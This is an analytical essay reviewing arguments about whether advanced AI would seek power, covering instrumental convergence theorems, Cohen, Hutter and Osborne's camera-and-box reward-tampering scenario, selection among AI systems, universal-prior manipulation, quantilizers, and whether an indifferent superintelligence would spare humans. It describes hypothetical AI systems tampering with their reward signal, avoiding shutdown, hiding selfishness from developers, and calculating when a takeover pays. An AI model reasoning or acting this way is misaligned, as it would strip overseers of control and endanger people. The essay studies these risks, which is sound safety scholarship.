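In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow worked out what would follow if an agent's desires were chosen at random. He found that the agent would still favour choices that leave less to chance, choices that protect its present desires and choices that give it more options later. He didn't find a similar bias towards acquiring resources or towards power in general. The preference for leaving less to chance may also make a machine less likely to revolt, since a revolt would be a gamble.

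Gallow complained that some definitions make the value of power trivial. If "power" means being able to get what you want without giving anything up, then everyone has a use for it, but we can't infer from this what anyone will do.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tried to find a definition that avoids this problem. He described a "random agent", which always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, and whose utilities for the possible outcomes come from a random process. He assumed only that the process favours no outcome in advance, rules out no set of utilities, and practically never produces an agent that values all outcomes equally.

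He then defined three degrees of instrumental convergence for a random agent choosing between two positions, one of which offers more power. Power is *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to, and *absolutely* convergent if it is practically certain to. Each condition must hold for every random process that meets his assumptions.

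For Tarsney, power is the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. "Wider" can mean at least four things, which we can illustrate with somebody who cares about how a die lands and has to choose which die to roll:

| Your options give you more power if they… | Less power | More power | Degree of convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
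| include all the other lotteries and some new ones | A fair die | A choice between a fair die and one that favours six | Strict |
| surround the other lotteries, so that you can improve on them in every direction | A fair die | A die that you can load slightly towards any face | Absolute |
| include a copy of the other lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and some new ones | A die that favours six | A choice between a fair die and one that favours one | Weak |
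| surround such a copy | A die that favours six | A die that favours one by the same amount, which you can also load slightly towards any face | Strict |

The second definition gives the strongest result. Whatever number you are hoping for, a die that you can load towards it is better than a fair one. Under the fourth definition, somebody who badly wants a six may still choose the less powerful die, so the result is only that a random agent is more likely to choose the more powerful one. The third definition is weaker because the extra options may appeal only to agents who would have chosen that side anyway.

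Tarsney used the first two definitions to defend several items on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists. A dead agent can no longer affect anything, whereas a living one can usually get much the same result as dying by doing nothing. Survival therefore adds options and removes practically none. Free information also never removes an option, because you can always ignore what you learn. This is closely related to a theorem that I. J. Good published a year after his paper on the ultraintelligent machine. Money, energy and computing power are a little like the die that you can load towards any face, though this takes more idealisation, since no resource helps with everything.

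These results are more informative than the tautology that bothered Gallow. An agent may accept a small risk of a bad outcome to gain power in the first sense, and any random agent will accept a small enough risk to gain it in the second. But Tarsney admitted that real choices rarely fit either definition exactly. Nearly everything we do, such as choosing a career, closes off some possibilities.

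In many cases, neither option offers more power in any useful sense. For example, if there are ten possible outcomes, one option might remove one of them and leave the other nine equally likely, while the other option raises the probability of one outcome to 25 per cent and leaves the rest at about 8 per cent each.

- An agent that is easy to please likes nine of the outcomes and hates the tenth. If it removes the tenth, it is certain to be satisfied. If it raises the probability of an outcome it likes, its chance of being satisfied is only 92 per cent.
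- An agent that is hard to please likes only one of the outcomes. If it removes one of the others, it has an 11 per cent chance of getting what it wants. If it raises the probability of the one it likes, it has a 25 per cent chance.

Easily pleased agents want protection from the worst outcome, while demanding ones want a better chance of the best. Tarsney used this example to prove that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will prefer. We often need to know something about a machine's goals to predict which option it would choose, but the argument from instrumental convergence was meant to work without that knowledge.

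### Enough power to disempower people

The claim that power would help with most goals is therefore roughly right, with exceptions for detours and for options that can't be ranked. For the theorems to support the claim that agents will seek power, the agents must be retargetable and their goals close to random. Neither claim is enough to predict catastrophe, which would require machines to seek enough power to take permanent control away from humanity.

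Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of any other agents. But they offered this as an extrapolation, and said they did not yet understand formally when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

Thorstad pointed out that avoiding shutdown is different from taking over. If a machine were already trying to disempower humanity, a tendency to avoid shutdown would explain why we couldn't simply switch it off, but not why it was trying to take over. Even a machine with a harmless goal might come into conflict with people who want to turn it off, but it could also hide a copy of itself, bargain or make itself too useful to lose. It would need a further reason to take control of everyone.

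Keeping options open may even be a reason to leave people alone. As Thorstad reported, Gallow argued that disempowering humans could reduce a machine's options, because it would have fewer other agents to interact with. This is a better argument against killing people than against controlling them. A machine that kept people alive but powerless could still interact with them in many ways, and might have more control over those interactions.

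Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from somebody else. Tarsney gave the example of a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but if any one of them asked for something else, the others would go along with it. Each of them then has complete power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, so whether a machine would compete with us depends partly on how far its goals differ from ours.

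The theorems come closest to supporting a forecast of catastrophe when the machine has a real chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. The problem of ranking options then mostly disappears. The easily pleased agent could rule out the outcome it hates and the demanding one could secure the outcome it wants, so both would find such power attractive. Tarsney concluded that instrumental convergence predicts more about machines that could realistically gain this power, and much less about machines in a world like ours, where nobody can realistically expect to gain it and trying is very risky.

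The speed of an intelligence explosion could determine whether one system can gain near-absolute power. It might be able to if it became far more capable than everything else within days, as Bostrom thought possible. If many systems improved at about the same rate, each would have to take into account the others and the people and institutions using them.

Even a machine that could take over would have to compare trying to do so with leaving people in charge. Suppose complete success is worth 1 to the machine, a failed takeover is worth 0, and leaving people in charge is worth v. The machine will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is greater than v. It would need better than a 95 per cent chance if people would let it achieve 95 per cent of what it wants, but a 6 per cent chance would be enough if they would let it achieve only 5 per cent.

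The sum leaves out any dislike of taking over in itself. Tarsney suggested that if we know nothing about a machine's preferences, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so the possibility of an aversion changes little on average. But developers can train a system to accept shutdown and to avoid taking control it doesn't need. If that training works, the machine has a reason not to seize power even when it would probably succeed. If the training works only while the machine is weak, v and the chance of success matter a great deal, and a superintelligence's chance could be very close to 1.

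## What different kinds of algorithm would do if made very powerful

The method developers use to build a machine partly determines whether they can train it not to seize power. One reading of the claim about generic algorithms is that a standard method would become dangerous if run with vastly more computing power.

### The box, the camera and the piece of paper

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne made this claim about reinforcement learning in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). In 1933, the pathologist William Thompson considered an early version of the reinforcement learning problem, in which a doctor has two untested treatments and a long queue of patients, and wants to cure as many of them as possible. She has to try both treatments to find out which is better, but that means giving some patients the worse one. In the general problem,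 an agent has to find out how its actions affect its reward while collecting as much reward as it can.

Now imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to report how good the world is. A camera shows this number to an agent, which chooses its actions to maximise it. In an article that The Decoder published, Cohen and Hutter described what a sufficiently advanced agent would do:

1. It notices that its past rewards have always matched the number on the box. They have also always matched the number the camera saw.
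2. It therefore has two hypotheses about what produces reward, and both fit everything that has happened so far.
3. It tests them by putting a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera.
4. Its reward matches the number on the paper, so the box hypothesis is false.
5. From then on, it tries to make sure that the camera sees a 1 for ever.
6. There is always some risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a meddling human will damage the camera, and the agent can always use more energy to reduce that risk. It ends up competing with people for all the usable energy on Earth. If it wins, there is none left for us.

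Nobody in this story gives the agent the wrong reward, and the box works perfectly. The conclusion depends instead on six assumptions, which are roughly these:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of hypotheses about its environment.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its makers want it to believe.
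4. Testing the two hypotheses costs it little.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule out some achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat less capable ones in any contest that it is possible to win.

The makers can't easily get around the third assumption by punishing the trick with the paper. If they send the agent a 0 whenever they catch it, the agent learns that its reward matches whatever signal finally arrives, which gives it a reason to control the signal.

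Whether the agent runs the test depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose it gives up 1 unit of reward to run the test and, if the camera hypothesis is true, showing the camera a 1 would bring 0.4 more reward per step than improving the world. If the agent gives that hypothesis a 1 per cent chance and plans 1,000 steps ahead, its expected gain from the test is 0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 4 units, so it runs the test. If it plans only 100 steps ahead, the expected gain is 0.4 units, which is less than the 1 unit it would give up, so it doesn't.

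Cohen and colleagues had already used a short horizon as a safety measure in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). Their agent works with a human operator in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward it gets before the door opens, so power over the outside world would come too late to be useful.

Limiting reward doesn't have the same effect. The agent with the camera can get at most 1 per step, but it can always make getting that 1 a little more likely.

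Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, had earlier imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its own inputs in any way. They thought that an agent seeking reward would use the box, but that one seeking knowledge would not, because it would learn nothing from inputs it had written itself. The reward-seeking agent becomes dangerous through Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's sixth step, which gives it a reason to keep everyone else away from the box.

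### Whether a trained system wants its reward

All this assumes that the agent is trying to get reward. Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a trained system need not be doing so. He also denied that the system learns from reward how good an outcome is. Rewarding a robot for picking up rubbish strengthens whatever in the robot recognised the rubbish, moved towards it and put it away. The robot may end up tidying rooms without trying to get reward.

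A common training rule shows why. After each attempt, the computer changes the network's numbers by

learning rate × reward × (the direction that makes the action just taken more likely)

Reward here only scales how much training reinforces actions the system actually took. If the robot has never covered its camera, training has never strengthened that behaviour, however much reward it would have brought.

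Cohen replied in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay he wrote for a prize competition. He conceded that an agent could collect all the reward in chess just by trying to win. But an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each, can't know in advance what scores points. To do well, it has to form theories about where the reward comes from, test them, and act on the best one. Cohen argued that an agent that had learned to do this in games would consider doing it elsewhere, and would find that it worked there too.

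The two sides also drew different conclusions from human behaviour. Our brains learn partly from a chemical reward signal, but few of us spend our lives maximising dopamine. Cohen thought we could infer little about reinforcement learners from this, because people also have innate drives. For example, many people remember being attracted to others before they had any experience that could have rewarded it. But his point also weakens the comparison between his agent and a language model, which acquires many tendencies by learning to predict text before anyone rewards it.

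Who is right probably depends on the algorithm. Some programs predict how much reward each course of action will bring and choose the one with the most. These programs aim at predicted reward, so Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument applies to them if its other assumptions hold. Turner's account fits programs that only strengthen or weaken tendencies to act. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum post asking for proofs or experiments that would settle the question, mentions that the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner and thought reward was the target for a broad range of algorithms.

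Today's leading language models are closer to Turner's description. But developers train them on many tasks that are scored differently, similar to Cohen's series of video games. Working out what earns a high score could become a useful habit across these tasks, and some models do hack their rewards.

Even a robot that cared only about tidy rooms could have a reason to seize its reward signal, because further training might make it care about something else. Turner's reply therefore removes one reason for seizing the signal but does not affect the general argument from instrumental convergence.

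Cohen put the chance of catastrophe at 39 per cent or more. He estimated the chance of each route to survival generously and added the estimates as if no two routes could happen together, which gave a 61 per cent chance of survival. People stopping dangerous systems by law, surveillance or force made up 48 points, nobody ever being careless made up 3, and the assumptions failing made up 10. The last figure is low partly because he counted that route only if at least one assumption failed for every dangerously capable agent that careless people ever ran. Cohen's total would therefore hardly change if Turner were right about most systems but not all.

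### Selection among competing systems

Even if an AI system has never wanted reward or anything else, it might belong to a population in which the most harmful designs spread. *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)* (Berglas, 2008) argued that evolution gave people love and loyalty because these helped them raise children and survive in tribes. An AI system can copy itself onto more hardware, so it needs neither children nor a tribe. But it does need to avoid dying, because only the intelligences that survive will be left in the long run. Berglas expected the strongest to take over the others' computers until only one remained, and he asked why it would waste even 1 per cent of the world's resources on us.

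As Berglas admitted, it is true by definition that only survivors survive, but this doesn't tell us what helps a system survive. Labradors, for example, have done very well by being pleasant to people. Selection also requires a population, so competition would no longer shape the aims of a single intelligence once it had taken over. How it treated humans would depend on the aims it already had.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gave a more careful version. He used three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin had set out for natural selection:

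- **Variation.** Individuals differ from each other.
- **Retention.** Each new version resembles earlier ones.
- **Differential fitness.** Some variants spread faster than others.

AI systems meet all three conditions for natural selection, because companies sell different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever sells. Hendrycks argued that selection would favour selfish systems, meaning those whose behaviour spreads their own kind at others' expense, whether or not they intend it. A lion that kills another male's cubs isn't malicious, but it has more offspring because the mother is soon ready to mate again.

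In Hendrycks's main example, one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while a less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The second agent can do everything the first can, and more. If it earns more money, other companies will copy it. Building an altruistic system doesn't solve the problem, because a rival can take its customers with a less altruistic one.

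Suppose the second kind of agent wins enough business to produce 20 per cent more copies than the law-abiding kind in each generation. If it starts as 1 per cent of all agents, it will make up about half after 25 generations and 99 per cent after 50. Suppose also that regulators catch some of the law-breaking agents in each generation and withdraw them before anyone copies them. If they catch one in six, the advantage disappears, since 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. If they catch half, the law-breaking agents practically die out within ten generations. Lewontin's three conditions hold in all these cases, so they don't determine which kind will win.

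Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, made this objection using domestic animals as an example. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, but people decide which of them breed. Breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from breeding, so many breeds became meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich accused Hendrycks of starting with Lewontin's broad definition of natural selection and then drawing a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, in which nobody is choosing.

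They gave other reasons to doubt that AI development is much like evolution in the wild. Companies borrow ideas from each other, whereas animals inherit mostly from their parents. Engineers also make large planned changes instead of the mostly small, blind ones that evolution makes. GPT-5, for example, didn't come from slightly different copies of GPT-4 competing with each other. AI systems have since begun to lead some of the research on their successors, but people still decide which models to release.

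Competition doesn't have to make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete for passengers, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

The comparison with airlines is weaker when an AI harms people other than its buyer. A passenger has a reason to avoid an unsafe airline, but a company whose AI agent quietly cheats other companies may be satisfied with it. Boudry and Friederich accepted that buyers may want something dangerous. An army could breed AI systems to be lethal, just as some people breed dogs to be vicious. Such systems would be domesticated in the sense that people control their reproduction, but they wouldn't be safe.

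They also considered a system that hides its selfishness from the people selecting it. They replied that this seems to assume the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain, and that each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without its designers noticing and reacting. The circularity objection isn't entirely convincing, because if systems vary, some may be slightly selfish by chance, and those that hide it best will be the hardest to remove. Darwin wrote that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". This limit mattered little to dog breeders, since a dog can't pretend to be tame for years, but it could be a serious problem for developers who can't read their models' goals.

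Hendrycks is right if buyers reward systems that cut corners and too few of those systems get caught, whereas Boudry and Friederich are right if people control which systems spread, prefer harmless ones and can usually identify them. Even Boudry and Friederich expect selfishness to emerge if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves and competing for computers without human supervision. Berglas's prediction fits this case best.

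A superintelligence might escape blind selection by planning its own improvements. Boudry and Friederich thought this more likely than a return to natural selection. We would then have to ask again what it wanted, and evolutionary theory would be little help in answering.

### An ideal predictor

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?* (2016) that an ideal predictor could be dangerous, even though it only makes predictions and neither seeks reward nor copies itself. Agents inside its own hypotheses might manipulate it.

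The ideal predictor considers every computer program that could have produced the data it has seen. It gives each program a starting weight of

2^(−L)

where L is the program's length in bits. It then discards programs that got past data wrong and combines the predictions of the rest according to their weights. A program that is one bit shorter counts for twice as much, and one that is ten bits shorter counts for about a thousand times as much. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI makes its predictions in roughly this way.

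Christiano's argument goes like this:

1. Some very short programs simulate entire universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings evolve in some of these universes.
2. Some of those beings work out that people elsewhere use ideal predictors to make important decisions, and they want to influence the decisions.
3. They write a sequence of data at some easily described place in their universe. One of the predictor's hypotheses is now "simulate that universe and read what it says there".
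4. For a long time, they write exactly what the predictor is about to see, so the hypothesis survives.
5. When an important decision comes up, they write something else. Whoever relies on the prediction does what the beings wanted.

For this to work, the beings' hypothesis needs at least as much weight as the honest one. The honest hypothesis has to describe the laws of our universe and also specify which of its many sensors the data comes from. Christiano thought the beings' hypothesis could be shorter, because they would concentrate on the much smaller number of sensors that feed important decisions. If the honest hypothesis took 300 bits and theirs took 290, the predictor would give theirs about a thousand times as much weight. These figures are invented, and nobody knows which hypothesis would be shorter.

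The predictor in this argument has no goals and never miscalculates. The harm comes from the goals of beings it must simulate to consider every possibility.

Making language models bigger doesn't necessarily bring them closer to Christiano's ideal predictor. No real computer could run that predictor, because it would have to simulate whole civilisations for as long as they took to evolve. A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each word, which is far too little for this. Training also adjusts one network a little at a time. A network that used part of its capacity to simulate the beginnings of a universe would predict text worse than one that used it for grammar and facts, so training would work against the simulation long before it produced a civilisation. Getting closer to Christiano's predictor would require something much more like a search through all possible programs.

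*Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a system may create other optimisers as parts of itself, intentionally or not, and that these may work against its goals. A model that predicts what people write has to represent how they scheme. If it could predict every email a brilliant fraudster would send, somebody could commit fraud just by sending those emails. The victims would be harmed even though the model would still have no goals of its own.

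### Settling for good enough

Much of the danger in the camera example comes from maximising, so an obvious remedy is to build machines that maximise less. The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best.

We could apply this in two ways to a machine that makes paperclips, and neither is obviously safe. We could give it the goal of making ten paperclips and have it maximise the chance of success. After making ten, it might use the rest of the world's resources to check its count, much as the other agent protects its camera. Alternatively, we could tell it to accept any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of producing ten paperclips. Buying a box of them would qualify, but so would taking over a steelworks, and the rule doesn't determine which acceptable plan the machine will choose.

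The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a way to choose in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2016), which Cohen recommended to listeners of Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A quantilizer works in four steps:

1. Start with a set of plans and a probability for each, such as how likely a sensible person would be to choose it.
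2. Rank the plans by how well the machine expects them to do.
3. Keep only the top fraction q, measured by probability.
4. Choose one of the remaining plans at random, using the original probabilities.

Suppose the manager of a charity is equally likely to think of any of 1,000 fundraising plans. A machine scores them from 1 to 1,000. The plan that scores 1,000 is a fraud that would destroy the charity, but its score doesn't reflect this.

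| How the machine chooses | Average score | Chance of choosing the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 plans | 500.5 | 0.1% |
| At random from the top 10% | 950.5 | 1% |
| At random from the top 1% | 995.5 | 10% |
| Always the highest score | 1,000 | 100% |

The 10 per cent quantilizer gets most of the benefit of maximising with a small part of the risk. More generally, suppose a quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of choices. If a random choice from the whole set would be disastrous with probability d, the quantilizer's choice will be disastrous with probability at most d/q. This holds even if the scoring is wrong in the worst possible way, so it limits the damage from the errors a maximiser is most likely to find.

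The guarantee depends on how safe the original set of plans is. If people would choose a disastrous plan one time in a hundred, a 1 per cent quantilizer might choose one every time. A 1 per cent chance of disaster per decision also grows to about 63 per cent over 100 independent decisions.

A quantilizer also can't choose a plan that had no chance of being in the original set. To find plans that hardly any person would think of, it needs a very small q, which makes the guarantee much weaker. Developers who wanted superhuman results would therefore have a reason to use something closer to a maximiser, especially if their competitors did. Still, many developers already use a similar idea when they train a language model, penalising it for moving too far from an earlier version that mostly imitated human text. Cohen likewise made an exception for agents whose training keeps them close to imitating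 people.

### Whether a superintelligence must pursue goals

Satisficers and quantilizers would be a temporary solution if every sufficiently intelligent machine eventually became a maximiser. The coherence argument suggests that it would.

Suppose a machine prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. It has cocoa, and you offer to swap the cocoa for coffee if it pays you a penny. It accepts, then pays another penny to swap the coffee for tea, and a third to swap the tea for cocoa. It now has cocoa again but is three pence poorer, and you can repeat this until it runs out of money.

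An agent that maximises expected utility avoids this trap because it gives every option a number and prefers higher numbers, so its preferences can't be circular. On this argument, a superintelligence would not let itself be exploited this way, so it would behave as if it maximised expected utility. If so, the first premise of the case for harm, that a superintelligence will pursue goals, would follow from its intelligence alone.

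The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) that no theorem proves this. The theorems people cite either don't concern exploitation or assume too much. In particular, an agent can avoid exploitation without being able to compare every pair of options.

Perhaps you can't decide between a job in Leeds and a job in Lisbon. An extra £100 a year for the Leeds job may well not settle the matter, though it would if you valued the two jobs exactly equally. This seems to let somebody exploit you. You start with the Leeds job with the extra £100, and you agree to swap it for the Lisbon job, since you don't prefer either. Then you agree to swap the Lisbon job for the Leeds job without the extra money, which you like less than what you had at the start.

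You can prevent this by never choosing an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. You would then refuse the second swap, so nobody could exploit you in this way, even though you still had no preference between Leeds and Lisbon. You would not have to give each job a number.

Thornley hoped to use such gaps to make machines safer. A machine might care how well it did its work before being switched off but have no preference between being switched off today or tomorrow. It would then have no reason to use resources to change the date. Developers would have to find a way to train a machine to be like this, but the coherence argument doesn't show that it would stop being like this as it became more intelligent.

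In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales also concluded that the simple argument fails. Moreover, a machine that is exploitable in principle may lose little or nothing in practice. The machine with circular tastes in drinks loses money only if someone finds out about them and offers the right trades. Exploiting it may never be worth anyone's time, or the machine may notice after losing a few pence and refuse to continue.

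Even if the coherence argument worked, its conclusion could be almost empty. The AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A machine that only twitches perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to histories in which it twitches exactly as it does and 0 to all others. Knowing that a machine is coherent therefore isn't enough to predict that it will seek resources, because we would still need to know that it cares about something resources would help with.

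Reward may not be able to express every goal either. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) questions the "reward hypothesis", the claim that every goal can be treated as maximising reward. If the hypothesis is wrong, even a superintelligence with clear goals might not be the kind of agent that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne describe.

So intelligence alone doesn't make a machine pursue goals, but customer demand may lead developers to build machines that do. People will pay a great deal for a system that can run a project for a year and work around obstacles, and such a system pursues a goal in any sense that matters to the argument that it would be harmful. It doesn't have to pursue the goal without limit, though. An employee can be excellent at finishing projects and still go home at six, stay within the budget and stop when the client cancels.

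## Whether an indifferent superintelligence would destroy people or leave them alone

An employee like that usually cares at least a little about the people around her. Suppose instead that developers end up with a superintelligence that pursues a goal, could overpower everyone, and doesn't care about people at all. The fifth premise of the case for harm is that such a machine would greatly harm people. This isn't obvious, because indifference is often harmless. Hardly anyone in Paris cares about the beetles in a Siberian forest, and that doesn't hurt the beetles. But the ants under the new road died because the builders had a use for the ground.

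The outcome therefore depends on what the machine would gain by harming people and what it would lose by leaving them alone.

### What people have that a machine could use

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis suggested that machines might eliminate the human race to get scarce resources, and Bostrom noted that human bodies are themselves a physical resource. Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, added that plants and animals store energy, which a machine could burn to get its projects going faster. Space holds far more energy than the Earth's forests, but Soares replied that the machine would take both, as long as the forests yielded more energy than it spent harvesting them.

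The machine could also kill everyone indirectly. As *On Eating the Sun* points out, the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, so it is the obvious resource to use. If the machine surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), the Earth would freeze.

People might also be a threat to a superintelligence, since a species that has just built one could build another that might compete with it. Soares thought it would be easier to get rid of people than to watch all of them forever. A commenter replied that the machine could assign several artificial police officers to every human, since running them would not take many more resources than keeping the humans alive. So this reason for harm is probably strongest early on, before the machine has the resources to police everyone.

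Christiano, commenting on Soares's post, thought ordinary industrial growth was a more likely danger than the Dyson sphere. A rough calculation shows why. People use about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If a machine's factories started at 20 terawatts and doubled their consumption every year, in a little over nine years they would give off a tenth as much heat as the Earth gets from the Sun, enough to warm it by about 7°C. About three years later they would give off as much heat as the Earth gets from the Sun, and the average temperature would be close to 70°C, even if the machine wanted nothing that belonged to us.

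### The price of leaving the Earth alone

The Earth is a disc of radius r as seen from the Sun, and the Sun's light spreads over a sphere whose radius is the distance d between them. The Earth's share of the light is therefore

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)²

Earth has a radius of 6.4 million metres and orbits 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Some people conclude that a superintelligence would hardly notice the loss of that light and would leave it to us.

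In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky compares expecting a superintelligence to leave Earth its sunlight with asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman with $170 billion, for $77. That is about the same fraction of his wealth as Earth's share of the sun's light, but he won't hand over the money just because he can afford to. Even if he spent his whole fortune on random things at $77 each, he could buy only about 2.2 billion of them, and there are many more things than that to spend $77 on.

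Yudkowsky also argued that the size of the Sun was irrelevant, because a machine whose goal was to keep us alive could do it with a far smaller one. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep eight billion people alive, and the sunlight that reaches the Earth supplies about 200,000 times as much.

Suppose sparing people would use up a share c of the machine's resources, and w is the largest share it would give up for their sake. It spares them if w is greater than c. Yudkowsky argues that if w is exactly zero, it makes no difference how small c is. This is correct, but a forecast of extinction therefore requires w to be zero or extraordinarily close to it.

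The argument that an indifferent superintelligence would destroy people also assumes that it would always have a use for more energy. Yudkowsky argued that if a company's AI took a one-kilowatt solar panel into the woods and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build a different one. He added that a lazy machine might build an energetic one to do its work, because that could take the least effort. The first argument shows that companies will want ambitious systems, but not that the ambition must be unlimited. The second is harder to dismiss, since a machine that doesn't care how its work gets done has no reason to limit its assistants' ambition.

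### A trillionth part of kindness

Christiano thought a superintelligence was unlikely to be completely indifferent to people. He guessed that killing everyone would gain a machine between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, and that keeping the Earth livable while the machine's industry grew would delay it by about a month. If so, even a very faint preference for keeping people alive would outweigh the gain. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and he thought most societies would give up much more than that to preserve the environment or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

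He developed the argument in the discussion under another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds we have observed, and they care slightly whether weaker creatures get what they want. One case can't show that such concern is common, but it makes it hard to be confident that a machine's regard for us would be below one part in a trillion, especially if the machine has many different preferences, any of which might concern people.

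Soares accepted that a machine might care a little about something like humans, but he doubted that it would care in a way we would want. He said he might pay $5 to give every fish what it wants, but he would rather spend it helping the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship, even though the fish might not be grateful. He also thought it easy to ruin people by granting their wishes before they are wise enough to choose them, as would happen to some teenagers if they could commit permanently to their current philosophy.

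Christiano answered that someone trying to help people who finds that they hate the help will normally try something else. Another participant asked why a machine worried about ruining us wouldn't leave us alone.

The history of pets partly supports Soares. People are fond of pugs, yet have bred them with such flat faces that many struggle to breathe. But people, unlike pugs, could tell the machine what they thought of its plans for them. Christiano's reply was also about creatures that can communicate clearly, and it seems right if the machine cares about what people want. It offers no reassurance if the machine merely likes having people around, or has its own idea of what a person should be.

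Two other comments in the same discussion are more troubling. One commenter loathed factory farming and wished chickens well, but would not mind a future without any chickens. A machine with that attitude to us might treat everyone alive gently and let the species die out. Another commenter asked why a machine with a trillionth part of kindness wouldn't also have an equally small wish to see its enemies suffer. Christiano agreed that it might have preferences about people that conflict with ours. He had disputed only the claim that it would probably have no preferences about people. If sparing people takes so few resources that a trace of kindness would save them, a trace of malevolence (a negative w) could also be enough to doom them.

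### What a person costs to keep

A machine with no regard for people might still keep them if they were useful. The economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage seems to promise this, because two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrated it with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
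| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both buns and hot dogs faster than Sylvania, but its lead is greater in buns. It therefore makes 60 buns and only 15 hot dogs, and swaps 30 of the buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Both countries end up with what they wanted and do less work.

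Now suppose that Freedonia could seize Sylvania's land and save three hours by farming it, while trade saves it only one. Ricardo's principle shows that trading is better than not trading, but not that it's better than taking the land. Yudkowsky pointed out that Europeans did not always get richer by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land.

The principle of comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that the weaker party can live on what it earns. A person who runs on 100 watts needs 2.4 kilowatt-hours of food energy a day. Crops turn roughly 1 per cent of sunlight into food, so growing that food takes about 240 kilowatt-hours of sunlight. Solar panels that were 20 per cent efficient would give the machine 48 kilowatt-hours of electricity from the same field. Suppose one of its robots can do the person's daily work on 10 kilowatt-hours. The machine will then pay her at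 most 10 kilowatt-hours a day, while the field that feeds her is worth 48. She still has a comparative advantage in something, and both sides would still gain from hiring her, but she would starve on the wage. Fox's plough horse was in the same position once the farmer had a tractor, and many of the remaining horses are kept by people who enjoy having them.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argued that human work might keep its value for longer than this suggests. They imagined a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 to do them in an hour, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. An AI that wants to find prime numbers might likewise pay people to maintain its computers so that it can spend all its computing power on primes, since there will always be more to find however clever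 it gets.

The lawyer is short of time, but an AI can copy itself, so it would probably be short of something else. If it lacks computer chips, human labor would be useful because human bodies don't need chips. If it lacks energy, people would compete with it for energy. Salib and Goldstein accepted that the AI would then have a strong reason to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

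A shortage of chips could protect people for years, while a superintelligence still depends on human factories and power stations, but it is unlikely to protect them forever. If the superintelligence can build its own chip factories, it can turn energy and raw materials into chips, and will eventually run short of energy or materials instead.

### Law between unequal parties

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argued that people worried too much about what machines would want. Someone who had to retire abroad, he said, would choose a country for its low prices and its laws against robbery, not for how its citizens answered a survey about their values. Similarly, people could live comfortably among far more capable robots if the robots respected property and kept the peace with us using the same law they used among themselves. In such a rich world, even a modest retirement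 income would buy a lot.

In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to Chalmers, Hanson suggested that the fear of robots with different values came from our ancestors' fear of strangers. People have since learned to live with strangers through trade, contracts, law and treaties, none of which requires the parties to want the same things.

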